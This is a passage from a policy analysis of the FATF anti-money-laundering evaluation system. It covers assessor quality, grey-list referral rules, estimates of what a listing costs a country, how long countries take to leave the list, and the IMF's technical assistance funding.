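The first report of the current round, MONEYVAL's on Latvia, stalled after two FATF delegations questioned its treatment of asset recovery. The IMF noted in 2023 that the FATF was revising its requirements on asset recovery, so the assessors were probably applying new rules with few precedents. Even good assessors would disagree about new rules at first, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that quality hasn't improved. The rating that MONEYVAL's Plenary lowered for Serbia was on confiscation, part of the same subject. In both cases, other governments noticed a possible problem before publication, which is the purpose of the review.

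Two European cases are weak evidence about Africa or Asia. MONEYVAL has the Council of Europe's backing, and many of its members have fairly well-staffed ministries. Elsewhere the round is at an earlier stage. ESAAMLG planned to start in 2025, GIABA (2026) was still revising its procedures in January 2026, and the APG's first evaluations are due in 2027.

The assessors' preparation has changed little. Their week-long course has the same structure as before, with new exercises and a new imaginary country to evaluate. But the shorter round requires more people. To cover about 200 jurisdictions in six or seven years, the network has to start 29 to 33 evaluations a year. Each needs three outside reviewers, so the network must find roughly 90 to 100 reviewers a year as well as the assessors, largely from the same pool of trained officials.

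### Why the quality varies

An official learns a lot from a first evaluation but may never do a second. The training course has no formal test. Organisers rate the participants, partly on a practice evaluation, and choose those who seem ready. Staying selective must be hard when a team is short of a legal expert and the visit is two months away. Even the outside reviewers don't always have experience, since according to the IMF's 2018 description they had to have conducted an evaluation under the current method only "where possible".

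Secretariat staff can make up for some of this, because they see many more reports than any assessor does. A small secretariat with vacancies has less of that experience to offer. The IMF joined the APG's evaluation of Papua New Guinea in 2023, having budgeted about half a full-time post for this kind of participation. The work took more than that, because IMF staff also had to mentor the evaluation and give the APG more structural support. The FATF had the same experience when it mentored other bodies. One evaluation can't show what is typical, but the smaller African bodies are unlikely to need less help than the APG, which is the largest regional body and has had Australian money from the start.

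Language can affect the quality of an evaluation as well as its cost. An English-speaking ESAAMLG assessor who examines a Mozambican law works from a translation of the Portuguese, and the outside reviewers usually do too, so a translation mistake can go unnoticed in every later check.

Effectiveness is harder to judge than technical compliance, where an assessor can at least point to a clause in a law. To rate effectiveness on the FATF's scale of high, substantial, moderate or low, an assessor must decide whether a country's results match its risks. Three money laundering convictions in five years would be a poor result for a regional banking centre with a large drug trade, but could be reasonable for an island with little crime. Assessors cannot interpret that number without a good picture of the country's risks, which many countries struggle to provide.

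The IMF says one cause of weaker reports is that many countries have only begun to organise their controls around their main risks, so the approach isn't widely understood or consistently interpreted. Peer review probably makes the problem worse in poor regions, because many of the assessors come from the administrations that are still learning the approach. An official whose own ministry has never produced a convincing risk assessment may have to find the faults in a neighbouring country's.

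Assessors also have less time to examine effectiveness than the FATF intended. It was supposed to be the focus of the last round, but technical compliance took more of their effort than expected. Each evaluation already took 12 to 14 months, up from about eight in the round before.

Specialists were still debating the basics when the FATF introduced effectiveness ratings. The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) was an independent study of IMF evaluations, based on interviews, a close look at four evaluations and visits to three countries. It praised the IMF for asking what anti-money-laundering systems were meant to achieve and whether they worked, and for pushing to clarify their objectives. If those objectives still needed clarifying, that would help explain why part-time assessors have measured progress towards them differently.

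Regional politics is the hardest cause to document, and the IMF's 2018 and 2023 reviews don't list it among the reasons for poor reports. Governments have an obvious motive for leniency because they judge each other in turn, and in a small body they have few other members to rely on. GABAC has seven members, so each report goes before six other governments that will also be evaluated. An assessor may also need the evaluated ministry's help with an investigation one day. A rival government, however, might prefer a harsh report. The consensus rule favours neither leniency nor harshness, since it makes any rating the assessors propose hard to change. MONEYVAL's members agreed to lower Serbia's rating, so in at least one case neighbours chose not to protect each other.

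### Low ratings and strict assessors

The average rating of a body's members is not enough to tell whether the body is strict or lenient. Poor regions could have low ratings because their systems work badly, because their assessors are strict, or for both reasons.

In an invented example, effectiveness ratings are scored from 0 for low to 3 for high, and members of a rich region average 1.5 while members of a poor region average 0.7. The gap of 0.8 equals the real difference in effectiveness plus any difference in how generously the assessors mark. At least three explanations fit this gap.

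| The poor region's assessors are | Real gap in effectiveness | Gap due to assessors | Gap in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strict as the rich region's | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Stricter | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| More lenient | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

In the last case, the poor region has the more lenient assessors and still gets the lower ratings.

Even perfectly fair assessors should find a large gap in the ratings. The IMF found in 2018 that countries generally scored better for technical compliance than for effectiveness. Passing a law takes far fewer resources than enforcing it for years, so a state with few supervisors and investigators should do worst on the effectiveness ratings.

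Because the burden of proof is on the country, the ratings partly measure how well it documents its work. The network's two-day training for governments includes advice on presenting evidence of effectiveness. A country whose police catch launderers but keep no usable statistics could receive a lower rating than its results deserve. Its assessors would have followed the rules, and assessors from another region would probably have given the same rating.

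The timing of evaluations also complicates comparisons. In the last round, the FATF began its evaluations in 2014, ESAAMLG and the APG in 2015, MONEYVAL in 2016, and GIABA and the EAG in 2018. The FATF extended its rules to cryptocurrency firms in 2018 and 2019 and tightened those on company ownership in 2022. A country evaluated late could therefore face requirements that didn't exist when another region's members were evaluated.

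Researchers could adjust the ratings for national income or the general quality of government. If one body's members still scored unusually low, its assessors might be strict, or the adjustment might have missed something, such as a shortage of financial investigators. A shortage of skilled officials can also weaken both a country's performance and the assessors its region supplies, so the two effects are especially hard to separate in regions with few skilled officials, where the question matters most.

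Having the same evaluator work in several regions would help, and the IMF comes closest to that. In the last round it led evaluations of Italy, Canada, Mexico, Colombia, China, South Africa, Côte d'Ivoire and the British Virgin Islands. The IMF prefers that the FATF or a regional body evaluate such countries this time, so most of them should eventually have ratings from two evaluators. But the two reports will be several years apart, and a changed rating could reflect reforms, new rules or a stricter team. Eight countries are also a very small sample, and the IMF concentrates on places with important financial sectors or high risks.

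A cleaner test would have two teams rate the same evidence independently. A regional body could try this with little extra work on two or three Immediate Outcomes, using the country's submission and the notes from the visit. The IMF's 2018 and 2023 reviews report no such exercise and no attempt to separate strictness from capacity. Their evidence supports the claim that evaluators differ in quality, but it gives no sound basis for ranking the regional bodies by strictness. For example, low ratings for West African states are poor evidence that GIABA's assessors are either harsh or incompetent.

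### Professional assessors or peers?

One proposal is to replace borrowed officials with a permanent corps of paid assessors. They would evaluate countries in different regions, and so learn whether "moderate" means the same thing in Dakar as in Vienna. They would also have less reason to worry about offending a government that might later evaluate their own country.

The corps would need roughly 70 to 100 people to carry out 29 to 33 evaluations a year with five or six assessors each. This assumes that one place on a team takes half a full-time post, as the IMF budgeted for joining a regional body's evaluation. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, the assessors would cost $14 million to $20 million, not including travel and secretariat staff. Governments already pay much of this through the salaries of the officials they lend, but the cost is spread across many ministries. A corps would combine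 it into one visible bill, and someone would have to cover the poorest members' share.

The IMF's experience suggests that this money would be hard to find. Its evaluators are permanent specialists, and it led six or seven evaluations a year until its directors reduced that to two or three in 2014 and then to one or two in 2018. Staff have since completed about one a year because each takes so much work. The IMF says the World Bank has also cut back for lack of resources.

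In 2023, the IMF's directors generally supported, or were open to, a gradual increase to two IMF-led evaluations and one led by a regional body each year from the 2028 financial year. But they made this conditional on moving resources from elsewhere, and some thought the existing pace was about right.

Peer review has advantages that a central corps of inspectors would lack. An official who has spent months examining another country's system goes home knowing the standard in detail, which is valuable to a ministry with only two specialists. Officials from small administrations also know what a small administration can realistically do. A minister may take criticism better from neighbouring governments than from inspectors employed by an organisation in which the country has no vote. Critics already complain that a few rich states write the rules, so a central inspectorate would probably add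 to the resentment.

The argument about learning, though, works only if weak administrations can spare officials to serve as assessors. Professional assessors would apply one interpretation of effectiveness more consistently, but they wouldn't make it easier to define, and their interpretation could still be wrong for a country like Niue.

A mixed team looks like the better use of limited money. On the same assumptions, putting one professional on every team would take about 15 to 17 full-time posts, or more if the mentoring in Papua New Guinea was typical. The professional could compare the proposed ratings with those in other regions while the draft was still easy to change, and train the other assessors during the evaluation.

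## What happens to a state that cannot meet the standard?

A state that does very badly in its evaluation usually gets a year to fix its worst problems. If it doesn't fix them, and its financial system is large enough, the FATF puts it on the grey list until it completes an action plan. A listing probably reduces the flow of foreign money into the country, though by less than the best-known estimate. Under rules announced in October 2024, the FATF expects to list far fewer poor states, but the process still barely distinguishes a government that won't act from one that lacks the staff to.

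### From a weak report to the grey list

The FATF refers a state to the ICRG, its review group for weak performers, when the state's ratings cross any of four limits. The table compares the last round's limits, from FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, with those in the October 2024 text of the FATF's procedures. A technical rating of partially compliant or non-compliant counts as weak.

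| Test | Last round | New round |
|---|---|---|
| Weak technical ratings, out of 40 | 20 or more | 15 or more |
| Weak ratings on the six core Recommendations | 3 or more | 3 or more |
| Low or moderate effectiveness, out of 11 outcomes | 9 or more, at least two of them low | 9 or more, at least two of them low |
| Low effectiveness, out of 11 outcomes | 6 or more | 6 or more |
| Priority for active review | Financial sector of about US$5 billion or more | FATF member, or high-income country with more than two banks, or broad money above US$10 billion |
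| Observation period | 1 year | 1 year, but normally 2 for least developed countries |

The six core Recommendations cover the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious transaction reports. A state can therefore have a decent report overall and still face referral because its laws are weak in three of these areas.

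Any delegation from the FATF or a regional body can also nominate a country for review if it has direct knowledge of a serious problem, such as a persistent refusal to help foreign investigators. And the ICRG reviews states that block publication of their evaluations.

During the observation period, the state works on its Key Recommended Actions with the body that evaluated it. If a regional body approved the list of actions, one of the ICRG's four regional Joint Groups can first propose changes to it. FATF members keep the list that came with their report. A small state may therefore have to settle its list twice.

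The Joint Group then judges the state's progress and reports to the next ICRG meeting. If a regional body adopts a report in August 2026, the observation year would normally run from the FATF's October 2026 Plenary to October 2027, and the state could be listed in February 2028 at the earliest. A government that needs new laws and trained inspectors therefore has about 18 months after its report is adopted before it could be listed.

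If serious problems remain, the Joint Group draws up an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF asks the state for a high-level political commitment to it. The state goes on the grey list once the Plenary adopts the plan, so every government on the list has formally promised to reform. A government that refuses to commit or falls far behind faces a harsher public statement, usually called the black list, in which the FATF asks banks everywhere to apply extra checks. The FATF can then call for countermeasures. In October 2026 Iran and North Korea were still subject to countermeasures and Myanmar to extra checks, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

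Listed states normally report progress at every second Plenary, or at every Plenary if they have missed most of their deadlines. About a year after the commitment, the ICRG can declare progress insufficient if the state has missed deadlines for most of its actions. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that in October 2026 the FATF put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

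When the ICRG thinks a state has finished its plan, it sends a team of at least five people, normally for two days, to confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last. The team meets a minister, officials and private firms, and visits the financial intelligence unit where relevant. The visit is far shorter than an ESAAMLG evaluation visit, which takes 13 to 16 working days, but the team has followed the country throughout and only has to check the plan.

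Algeria went through these last steps quickly. It made its commitment in October 2024, and by February 2026 the FATF had judged its plan substantially complete (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). The FATF removed Algeria from the list in June, after the visit. States removed from the list return to their regional body for follow-up, as Burkina Faso and Nigeria did with GIABA after leaving in October 2025 (FATF, 2025).

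### Which states the new rules spare

FATF (2022) had already lowered the limit for weak technical ratings from 20 to 15 in the first version of the new round's procedures, while keeping the US$5 billion test. On its own, that change would have brought more poor states into active review. The October 2024 changes make active review less likely for most of them.

Broad money is roughly the cash and bank deposits in an economy. A middle-income country with US$7 billion of it was above the old threshold and is below the new one. A rich island with three banks and US$3 billion used to fall below the threshold but now gets priority because of its income. FATF members get priority whatever their size. FATF (2024) said the changes could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round.

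States that meet a referral test but not the priority test go into the FATF's ICRG pool. They stay off the grey list and report to their regional body under enhanced follow-up. The ICRG looks at these states' risks at each Plenary and can move any of the states into active review.

The UN classifies some of the world's poorest countries as least developed, based on income, health and education, and economic vulnerability. FATF (2024) said that these countries would not get priority for review "unless the FATF agrees" that they pose a significant risk. The procedures adopted at the same time reverse this default for least developed countries with more than US$10 billion in broad money. Such a country stays out of the pool only if the ICRG reaches consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk.

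The difference in wording matters because decisions require consensus. One friendly delegation could keep a country out of active review under the announcement's wording, whereas under the procedures one hostile delegation could keep it in. The FATF amended the procedures again in June 2026, but the October 2024 wording is a good reason to treat the promised halving with some caution.

A least developed country that enters active review normally gets two years of observation instead of one. The extra year is a substantial concession to understaffed governments, which can't train and deploy bank inspectors in a few months. In the August 2026 example, the earliest listing would move from February 2028 to February 2029.

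### What a listing costs

Grey-listing harms a country through the reactions of private firms, not through any formal restriction on transactions. A bank may decide that checking customers from a listed country costs more than their business is worth, and an investor may use the list as a shortcut for judging risk.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by the IMF economists Kida and Paetzold (2021), gives the best-known estimate of the damage: capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when the FATF listed a country. Direct investment fell by 3.0 percent of GDP, portfolio investment (such as shares and bonds) by 2.9 percent, and other flows, including bank loans, by 3.6 percent. These add up to more than 7.6 because Kida and Paetzold estimated each effect separately.

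Their data covered 2000 to 2017, mostly for emerging and developing countries. The difficulty is that a country heading for the grey list often has other troubles that would scare off investors anyway. Kida and Paetzold therefore estimated an equation of this form:

inflow = α × listed + controls + country effect + error

Here "listed" is 1 from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it, and α is the effect of listing. There were 2,842 possible control variables, made up of different versions and combinations of interest rates, growth, exchange rates, credit ratings and other measures. The paper used lasso to choose among them. Lasso is a machine-learning method that penalises a model for every variable it keeps and so drops those that add little. The paper ran it once to find variables that predict inflows and once to find variables that predict listing, then put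 both sets into an ordinary regression with the listing variable.

The result is statistically strong, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent of GDP, but its size depends on the window around the announcement. The estimated fall was 4.8 percent with one quarter on either side and 8.2 percent with four. A wider window gives slow investors time to react, but it also includes more unrelated events.

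The sample is a bigger problem for studying weak states. The FATF listed 78 countries at some point in those years, but only 28 of them are among the 81 countries in the main estimate. Many dropped out because they lacked quarterly GDP figures or other data. A government that can't produce quarterly GDP figures is likely to be short of financial supervisors too, so the estimate leaves out many of the countries where it would matter most.

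The 7.6 percent figure is the fall in inflows as a share of quarterly GDP, not a fall in GDP itself. For a country with an annual GDP of US$40 billion, quarterly GDP is about US$10 billion, so inflows would fall by about US$760 million a quarter. In the paper's simpler analysis of events around each listing, money leaving the country also fell, by around 3 percent of GDP, and inflows recovered after the initial drop, so the net loss was smaller than the headline figure.

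*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated that bank and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, between a sixth and a third of the earlier estimate. In the US$40 billion economy, that is US$130 million to US$260 million a quarter. The paper used similar methods to select controls. It also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published each decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

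Part of the gap comes from what each paper measured. Lagarda and Verastegui set out to isolate the effect of the public announcement from what banks had already done during the evaluation. The full effect of being found deficient could therefore be larger than their figure. Kida and Paetzold's window opens well before the announcement, so it includes some early reactions but possibly also the effects of other bad news.

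The finding on removal is more worrying for small states. Only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflow comes back after a country leaves the list, probably because foreign banks have to pay to rebuild relationships they have closed. If inflows fell by 2 percent of quarterly GDP, a shortfall of 0.6 to 1.2 percent of quarterly GDP would remain after the government had done everything the FATF asked.

Earlier results were mixed. According to Kida and Paetzold, Kudrle studied 38 tax havens and found little systematic effect on bank flows, while Morse found that bank inflows fell by 15 to 16 percent, though only ten of the 39 countries in that study had been on the list. Collin, Cook and Soramaki used monthly payment records and found 7 to 10 percent fewer payments to listed countries, but no consistent change in payments from them. These are percentages of the flows themselves, so they can't be compared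 directly with shares of GDP.

*FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) challenged the idea that investors punish listed countries by re-running models that other researchers had used to support it. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Case-Ruchala and Nance's later work as evidence that the results change with the choice of countries and the definition of a listing. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) instead compared GDP per head in each blacklisted country with a weighted average of similar countries. Blacklisting lowered GDP per head in a third of the blacklisted countries. News of a major laundering case had no such effect at the national level, so blacklisting may hurt an economy more than the laundering does.

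Taken together, the studies suggest that a finance minister should plan for inflows to fall by perhaps 1 to 3 percent of quarterly GDP, with a real chance that the loss will be much larger or too small to notice. Ministers may well act on the higher figure, in which case the fear of a listing could push governments into reform even where markets would have barely reacted.

### How long it takes to leave

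By October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly identified 112 of them, 85 of which had since made the required reforms and left the process. SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, gives these totals in *"Black and grey" lists* and calls the process effective. But leaving the list only shows that a state has completed its reform plan. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering.

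The IMF found that almost 90 percent of listed countries took at least five years to leave the list. Recent exits have been much faster, at least when measured from the date of listing. Ten states left at the Plenaries of October 2025, June 2026 and October 2026.

| State | Listed | Removed | Months | Least developed country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | October 2024 | June 2026 | 20 | no |
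| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 | 24 | no |
| Monaco | June 2024 | October 2026 | 28 | no |
| Namibia | February 2024 | June 2026 | 28 | no |
| Nigeria | February 2023 | October 2025 | 32 | no |
| South Africa | February 2023 | October 2025 | 32 | no |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | October 2026 | 36 | no |
| Mozambique | October 2022 | October 2025 | 36 | yes |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 | 48 | yes |
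| Burkina Faso | February 2021 | October 2025 | 56 | yes |

None of the ten took five years. Adding 18 months for the observation period and the meetings around it would put only Congo and Burkina Faso over five years. The IMF may have been counting from an earlier stage or describing an older group of countries. The table also makes the process look better than it is, because it leaves out states that have not gotten off the list, such as Syria and Yemen, which were on it in February 2021 and still there in June 2026.

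The three least developed countries took 47 months on average, and the other seven took 29. We would expect this gap if a shortage of staff and money slows reform, but three countries are too few to prove much, and armed conflict disrupted government in all three. NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reported that Monaco, despite its tiny population, had substantially completed its plan by mid-October 2026. Being small seems to matter less than being poor, because a rich microstate can hire the specialists it lacks.

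### Pakistan and Papua New Guinea

Pakistan is the clearest case of a state that had the means to act but needed outside pressure to do so. The FATF listed it in June 2018 with a 27-item plan, mostly about terrorist financing. Pakistan missed the original 2019 deadline, and in 2021 it accepted a second, shorter plan on money laundering. It left the list in October 2022, after 52 months.

Pakistan has a large civil service, a central bank, and police and courts used to dealing with armed groups. Many items on the plan required technical work, but the hardest ones required the government to act against militant organisations it had long tolerated. In February 2020 a court convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, on terrorist financing charges. He had lived openly in Pakistan for years, so a lack of investigators can't have been the main obstacle.

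Pakistan faced pressure from the IMF as well as from the grey list. It needed IMF loans during these years, and the IMF's conditions included reforms against money laundering and terrorist financing. The finance ministry could tell the rest of the government that both the country's reputation and its next loan payment were at stake. The case is good evidence that outside pressure can change a government's choices, but weaker evidence about what the grey list can do alone, because a country that doesn't need an IMF loan has less to lose.

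Papua New Guinea's problem looks different. After the APG evaluated the country with IMF help, the FATF added it to the grey list in February 2026, on the same day as Kuwait. Prime Minister James Marape accepted the conclusions and welcomed the FATF's support, according to RNZ's *Papua New Guinea one step away from being blacklisted* (2026).

A country moves from the grey list to the black list only if it abandons its commitment or falls far behind on its plan, and very few do, so RNZ's headline was too gloomy. Papua New Guinea deferred its first progress report in June, according to the FATF's statement that month, but so did Kuwait, and newly listed states don't normally have to report at the first Plenary. By August, Papua New Guinea's parliament had sworn in the final members of a permanent committee on financial integrity and money laundering (Jimal 2026, *PARLIAMENT COMMITTEE SWORN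 TO GET PNG OFF THE FATF GREY LIST*). The country remained on the grey list in October.

These are signs of will, but they are fairly easy to give. A prime minister can accept a report quickly, and a parliamentary committee doesn't inspect banks or trace assets. If Papua New Guinea takes 32 months, the median for the ten jurisdictions that left recently, it will leave in October 2028. Leaving probably depends on whether the government can recruit and keep supervisors, investigators and prosecutors, and whether it lets them pursue people with political connections. Money and training would help with recruitment but would do little about political interference.

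The new rules might have spared Papua New Guinea, which was evaluated in the previous round. It isn't an FATF member, a high-income country or one of the UN's least developed countries, so the outcome would have depended on whether its broad money exceeded US$10 billion, not on how many financial investigators it had.

### Won't act or can't act?

The ICRG judges insufficient progress mostly by counting the actions a state has not completed on time. A state that misses the deadlines for most of its actions fails, whether ministers blocked the reforms or too few officials were available to finish them. The FATF asks separately about political commitment, but a willing government with too few staff can still miss its deadlines.

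The pattern of a state's progress is a better clue to whether it lacks staff or political will. Passing laws takes far fewer people than enforcing them, so a state that passes every law on its plan and then stalls on inspections is probably short of staff. If well-staffed agencies pursue ordinary criminals but never the president's friends, the problem is political will. Many countries will have both problems, and a government that doesn't want investigations has a reason to keep its investigators few and badly paid.

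The FATF grey-listed Kuwait and Papua New Guinea on the same day, although Kuwait could easily pay for any specialists it needed. Foreign banks may treat the two countries alike. Pressure makes sense when a government could comply and hasn't, but when it can't, losing foreign money may reduce the tax revenue it needs to pay inspectors. The longer observation period helps such a government by delaying the penalty. But the FATF grants it according to the UN's classification, which doesn't directly measure financial supervision, so a middle-income country with hardly any investigators gets no extra time.

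### Small states and financial centres

Critics object that the same limits apply to a minor economy and to a major financial centre, although failures in the centre do far more harm. Suppose a centre handles US$2 trillion of foreign money a year and fails to catch US$10 billion of dirty money, or 0.5 percent of the total. A small state handles US$4 billion and misses US$400 million, or 10 percent. The small state misses a share 20 times as large and will probably get the lower ratings, but the centre lets through 25 times as much dirty money.

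Afronomicslaw, a forum on international economic law and Africa, points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan rank among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy, yet the FATF has listed none of them. A high secrecy ranking isn't proof that a country breaks the FATF's rules, and the list has included wealthy places such as Monaco and the Cayman Islands. Still, money stolen from African treasuries often ends up in banks and property in richer countries, and it is reasonable to ask why the FATF usually lists the country the money left.

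The ratings explain much of the pattern. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, reports that 43 percent of FATF members reached high or substantial effectiveness in the last round, compared with 14 percent of regional bodies' members. If these figures are shares of all effectiveness ratings, the average regional-body member had about 1.5 good ratings out of 11 and 9.5 weak ones. That exceeds the limit of nine weak ratings, so it would avoid referral on that test only if fewer than two of the weak ratings were low. The average FATF member would have had about 6.3 weak ratings, well within the limit.

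The FATF replies that its safeguards are only as strong as those of the weakest jurisdiction. In the example, the US$4 billion would grow, because launderers would send more money through the small state once they learned that nobody checks its transfers.

This is a good argument for including small states in the system, but it doesn't show that they are as dangerous as large ones. If a state with two banks and few foreign banking partners suddenly passed on an extra US$50 billion, someone would notice. The large centre receiving the money would also have a second chance to stop it. Weak controls matter most in states that are well connected to foreign banks, so a sensible test would assess those connections as well as the controls.

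The FATF's size threshold is a rough version of such a test. It is easy to apply and hard for a government to manipulate, but it is based on broad money, which mostly measures domestic cash and deposits. It would miss most of the risk from Niue's ship register, or from a small island that registers thousands of companies for foreigners. The FATF relies on other governments to nominate such states, so one may be reviewed only if a larger country notices it.

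The new rules also do little about the quality of supervision in the biggest centres. FATF members now automatically get priority for review, but only if their ratings are bad enough for a referral. *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), from the London think tank RUSI, reports that RUSI's Tom Keatinge wanted the FATF to go further and hold international financial centres to higher standards. One way would be to lower the referral thresholds for countries that handle a large share of the world's cross-border money. But the FATF decides by consensus, and many of those countries are members that could block the change.

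Staying off the list protects the poorest states' access to foreign banks, but it doesn't give them more investigators. A country in the ICRG pool still has the same three years to complete its Key Recommended Actions, and its regional body has to analyse the results. If the FATF does halve its listings of low-capacity countries, more of that work will fall to regional secretariats that are already struggling to staff their evaluations.

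## Does technical assistance build lasting capacity?

Technical assistance is fairly good at helping governments write laws and supervision manuals. The evidence that it leaves behind officials who can use them is much weaker, partly because trained staff often leave and partly because hardly anyone checks what happens a few years later. Budgets are also small. The best-documented programme, a donor fund at the IMF, spends less than US$100,000 a year on the average country it helps.

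### Who provides the help

*Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism Thematic Fund* (Oomes, Corte Coi and colleagues, 2025), an external evaluation that the IMF commissioned, reports that at least ten international organisations and governments offer this kind of assistance, as do many private consultants. The organisations include the World Bank, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the Inter-American Development Bank and the European Commission, and the governments include those of Australia, Germany, Luxembourg, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

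Their experts review draft laws, write manuals and questionnaires for bank inspectors, train analysts in financial intelligence units and help governments assess their money-laundering risks. They do most of this during visits of a few days to two weeks, and hold video calls and comment on drafts in between. The IMF is strongest in bank supervision, and UNODC in work with police, prosecutors and judges.

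The World Bank has worked with about 120 countries on national risk assessments. Its help can last because any government can download the formulas, fill them in and repeat the exercise later. With the IMF's method, officials supply data and IMF staff run the model, so the result may be more rigorous but can look like a "black box" to the country being assessed. Oomes and colleagues recommended that the IMF leave low-risk, low-capacity countries to the World Bank. The IMF has since begun to simplify its method.

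The regional bodies mostly match members that need technical assistance with providers. They identify what each member lacks through evaluations and follow-up reports, and bring members and providers together at meetings held alongside their plenaries. The APG has a Donors and Providers Group, the CFATF has a Donors Forum, and ESAAMLG and GIABA hold technical assistance forums. The bodies also run training themselves, but outside funders usually pay for larger projects. For example, the African Development Bank is paying for ESAAMLG's five-country project, and Canada has contributed to the APG's work with its members.

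Efforts to match countries with providers often work badly. Providers tend to leave coordination to the receiving government, which gets the help free and has little reason to turn any of it down. One country accepted two courses on cryptocurrency firms from different organisations to see "if the second one is better than the first one". The IMF budgeted US$424,000 for a project with the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, then closed it after spending US$28,000 because the World Bank was already helping with the same work.

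IMF staff have been building a database of who provides technical assistance to which countries. The FATF welcomed the idea and asked the regional bodies to record their members' requests for assistance in the same way, which would create a marketplace for assistance. In 2026 the database was still a pilot, and the IMF was exploring whether to let other providers use it.

### How the IMF's fund chooses projects

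The IMF set up its AML/CFT fund in 2009. The third phase began in November 2020 and was due to end in April 2026. By April 2023 ten governments had pledged US$29.4 million for that phase, according to the IMF's *AML/CFT Thematic Fund Phase III Third Annual Report* (2023). That year the fund had 39 projects: 27 for single countries, three for groups of countries, five on one topic in many countries, and four for research or training materials. The IMF also received requests from 14 countries and expressions of interest from 19 others.

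A government must first ask for help. The IMF economists who cover the country must agree, and staff then visit to find out what its agencies need. The donors then approve the project and its budget through a steering committee. The fund has eight selection criteria, including the country's money-laundering risk, its commitment to reform, its ability to absorb the help and any links to IMF lending.

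The criteria have no scores attached, and one donor told the evaluators that it wasn't clear how the IMF ranked requests in practice. Oomes and colleagues found that one substantial project went to a country with low risks and moderate compliance. In another country, which had several more serious problems, the IMF trained central bank staff who were already quite capable. The IMF says it has since updated its method for choosing countries.

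According to the IMF's *AML/CFT Thematic Fund Phase III Sixth Annual Report* (2026), donors extended the fund's third phase to April 2027 instead of starting a successor in 2026. The IMF plans to replace it then with a fund that also covers corruption.

### Cambodia from start to finish

The IMF presents Cambodia as a success story. In 2017 the APG published an evaluation that rated the country compliant or largely compliant with 21 of the 40 Recommendations. It rated effectiveness low on seven of the 11 Immediate Outcomes, moderate on three and substantial on one. An IMF team began work that year on a national strategy, a new law, the financial intelligence unit and a way for supervisors to concentrate on the riskiest firms.

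By June 2018 the IMF team had finished a risk-based method for supervising commercial banks. Cambodia still joined the grey list in February 2019, with an action plan that required its financial intelligence unit to use the new supervision tools. The government launched its strategy in March 2019, and the new law took effect in July 2020. Meanwhile the team helped the unit write a procedures manual and trained its analysts, and the National Bank of Cambodia gave the unit more resources. The unit cleared its backlog of reports and sent investigators more and better intelligence. The team made eleven missions in total, two of them by video.

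Cambodia's count of good technical ratings rose from 21 to 32. The IMF says the country left the grey list in February 2022, but the FATF removed it in February 2023. The later date fits better with the IMF's statement that the project closed about two years before the removal, because the team was still delivering draft regulations in November 2020.

The IMF credits the project with a large contribution to four items on the action plan and a partial contribution to a fifth. That seems plausible, but the IMF was judging its own work, and its account has no figures for prosecutions or confiscations. The government was also under pressure from the grey listing to make the same reforms. Cambodia spent 48 months on the list, close to the 47-month average for the three least developed countries that left in 2025 and 2026, so there is no obvious sign that the project sped up its removal.

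Later events make the case look weaker. In October 2025 the US Treasury cut off Huione Group, a financial conglomerate based in Phnom Penh, from the American financial system. It had found that Huione laundered at least US$4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, a period that began before Cambodia left the grey list and ended almost two years after. Cambodia's financial intelligence unit may well be better than it was in 2017, but completing the action plan did not mean that the country could prevent large-scale laundering.

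### How much money reaches each country

Oomes and colleagues counted 73 countries that the fund was directly helping in August 2024. The table uses 73 for the third phase as planned in 2023 and uses the IMF's own count of 45 for the year to April 2026.

| Programme | Money | Countries | Per country | Per country per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF fund, third phase as planned in 2023 | US$29.4 million over 5.5 years | 73 | US$403,000 | US$73,000 |
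| IMF fund, spending in the year to April 2026 | US$4.3 million | 45 | US$95,000 | US$95,000 |
| African Development Bank project with ESAAMLG | US$5.2 million | 5 | US$1.04 million | US$208,000 if it lasts five years |

Sources differ on the number of countries. The IMF's webpage for the fund, *Anti-Money Laundering/Combating the Financing of Terrorism Thematic Fund for Capacity Development*, gives 57, which would raise the average per country for the whole phase to about US$516,000. Canada's contribution to the APG covers more than assistance, so a share per member can't be calculated.

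The averages overstate what a typical ministry gets, because they include research, administration and advisers who each cover a whole region. Of the US$30.1 million the fund had spent by April 2026, US$16.3 million went to direct assistance. Spending also varied widely between countries. The fund had spent US$730,000 on Paraguay and US$258,000 on South Sudan, which has far fewer officials.

The evaluators found that one five-day mission by an IMF expert had cost more than US$12,000 a day. At that price, a country's average yearly share of US$73,000 would cover about six days. Working online saves roughly US$15,000 per person for each week-long visit it replaces. Online work is fine for commenting on a draft law, but recipients generally prefer to learn new skills in person.

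### What the evaluators measured

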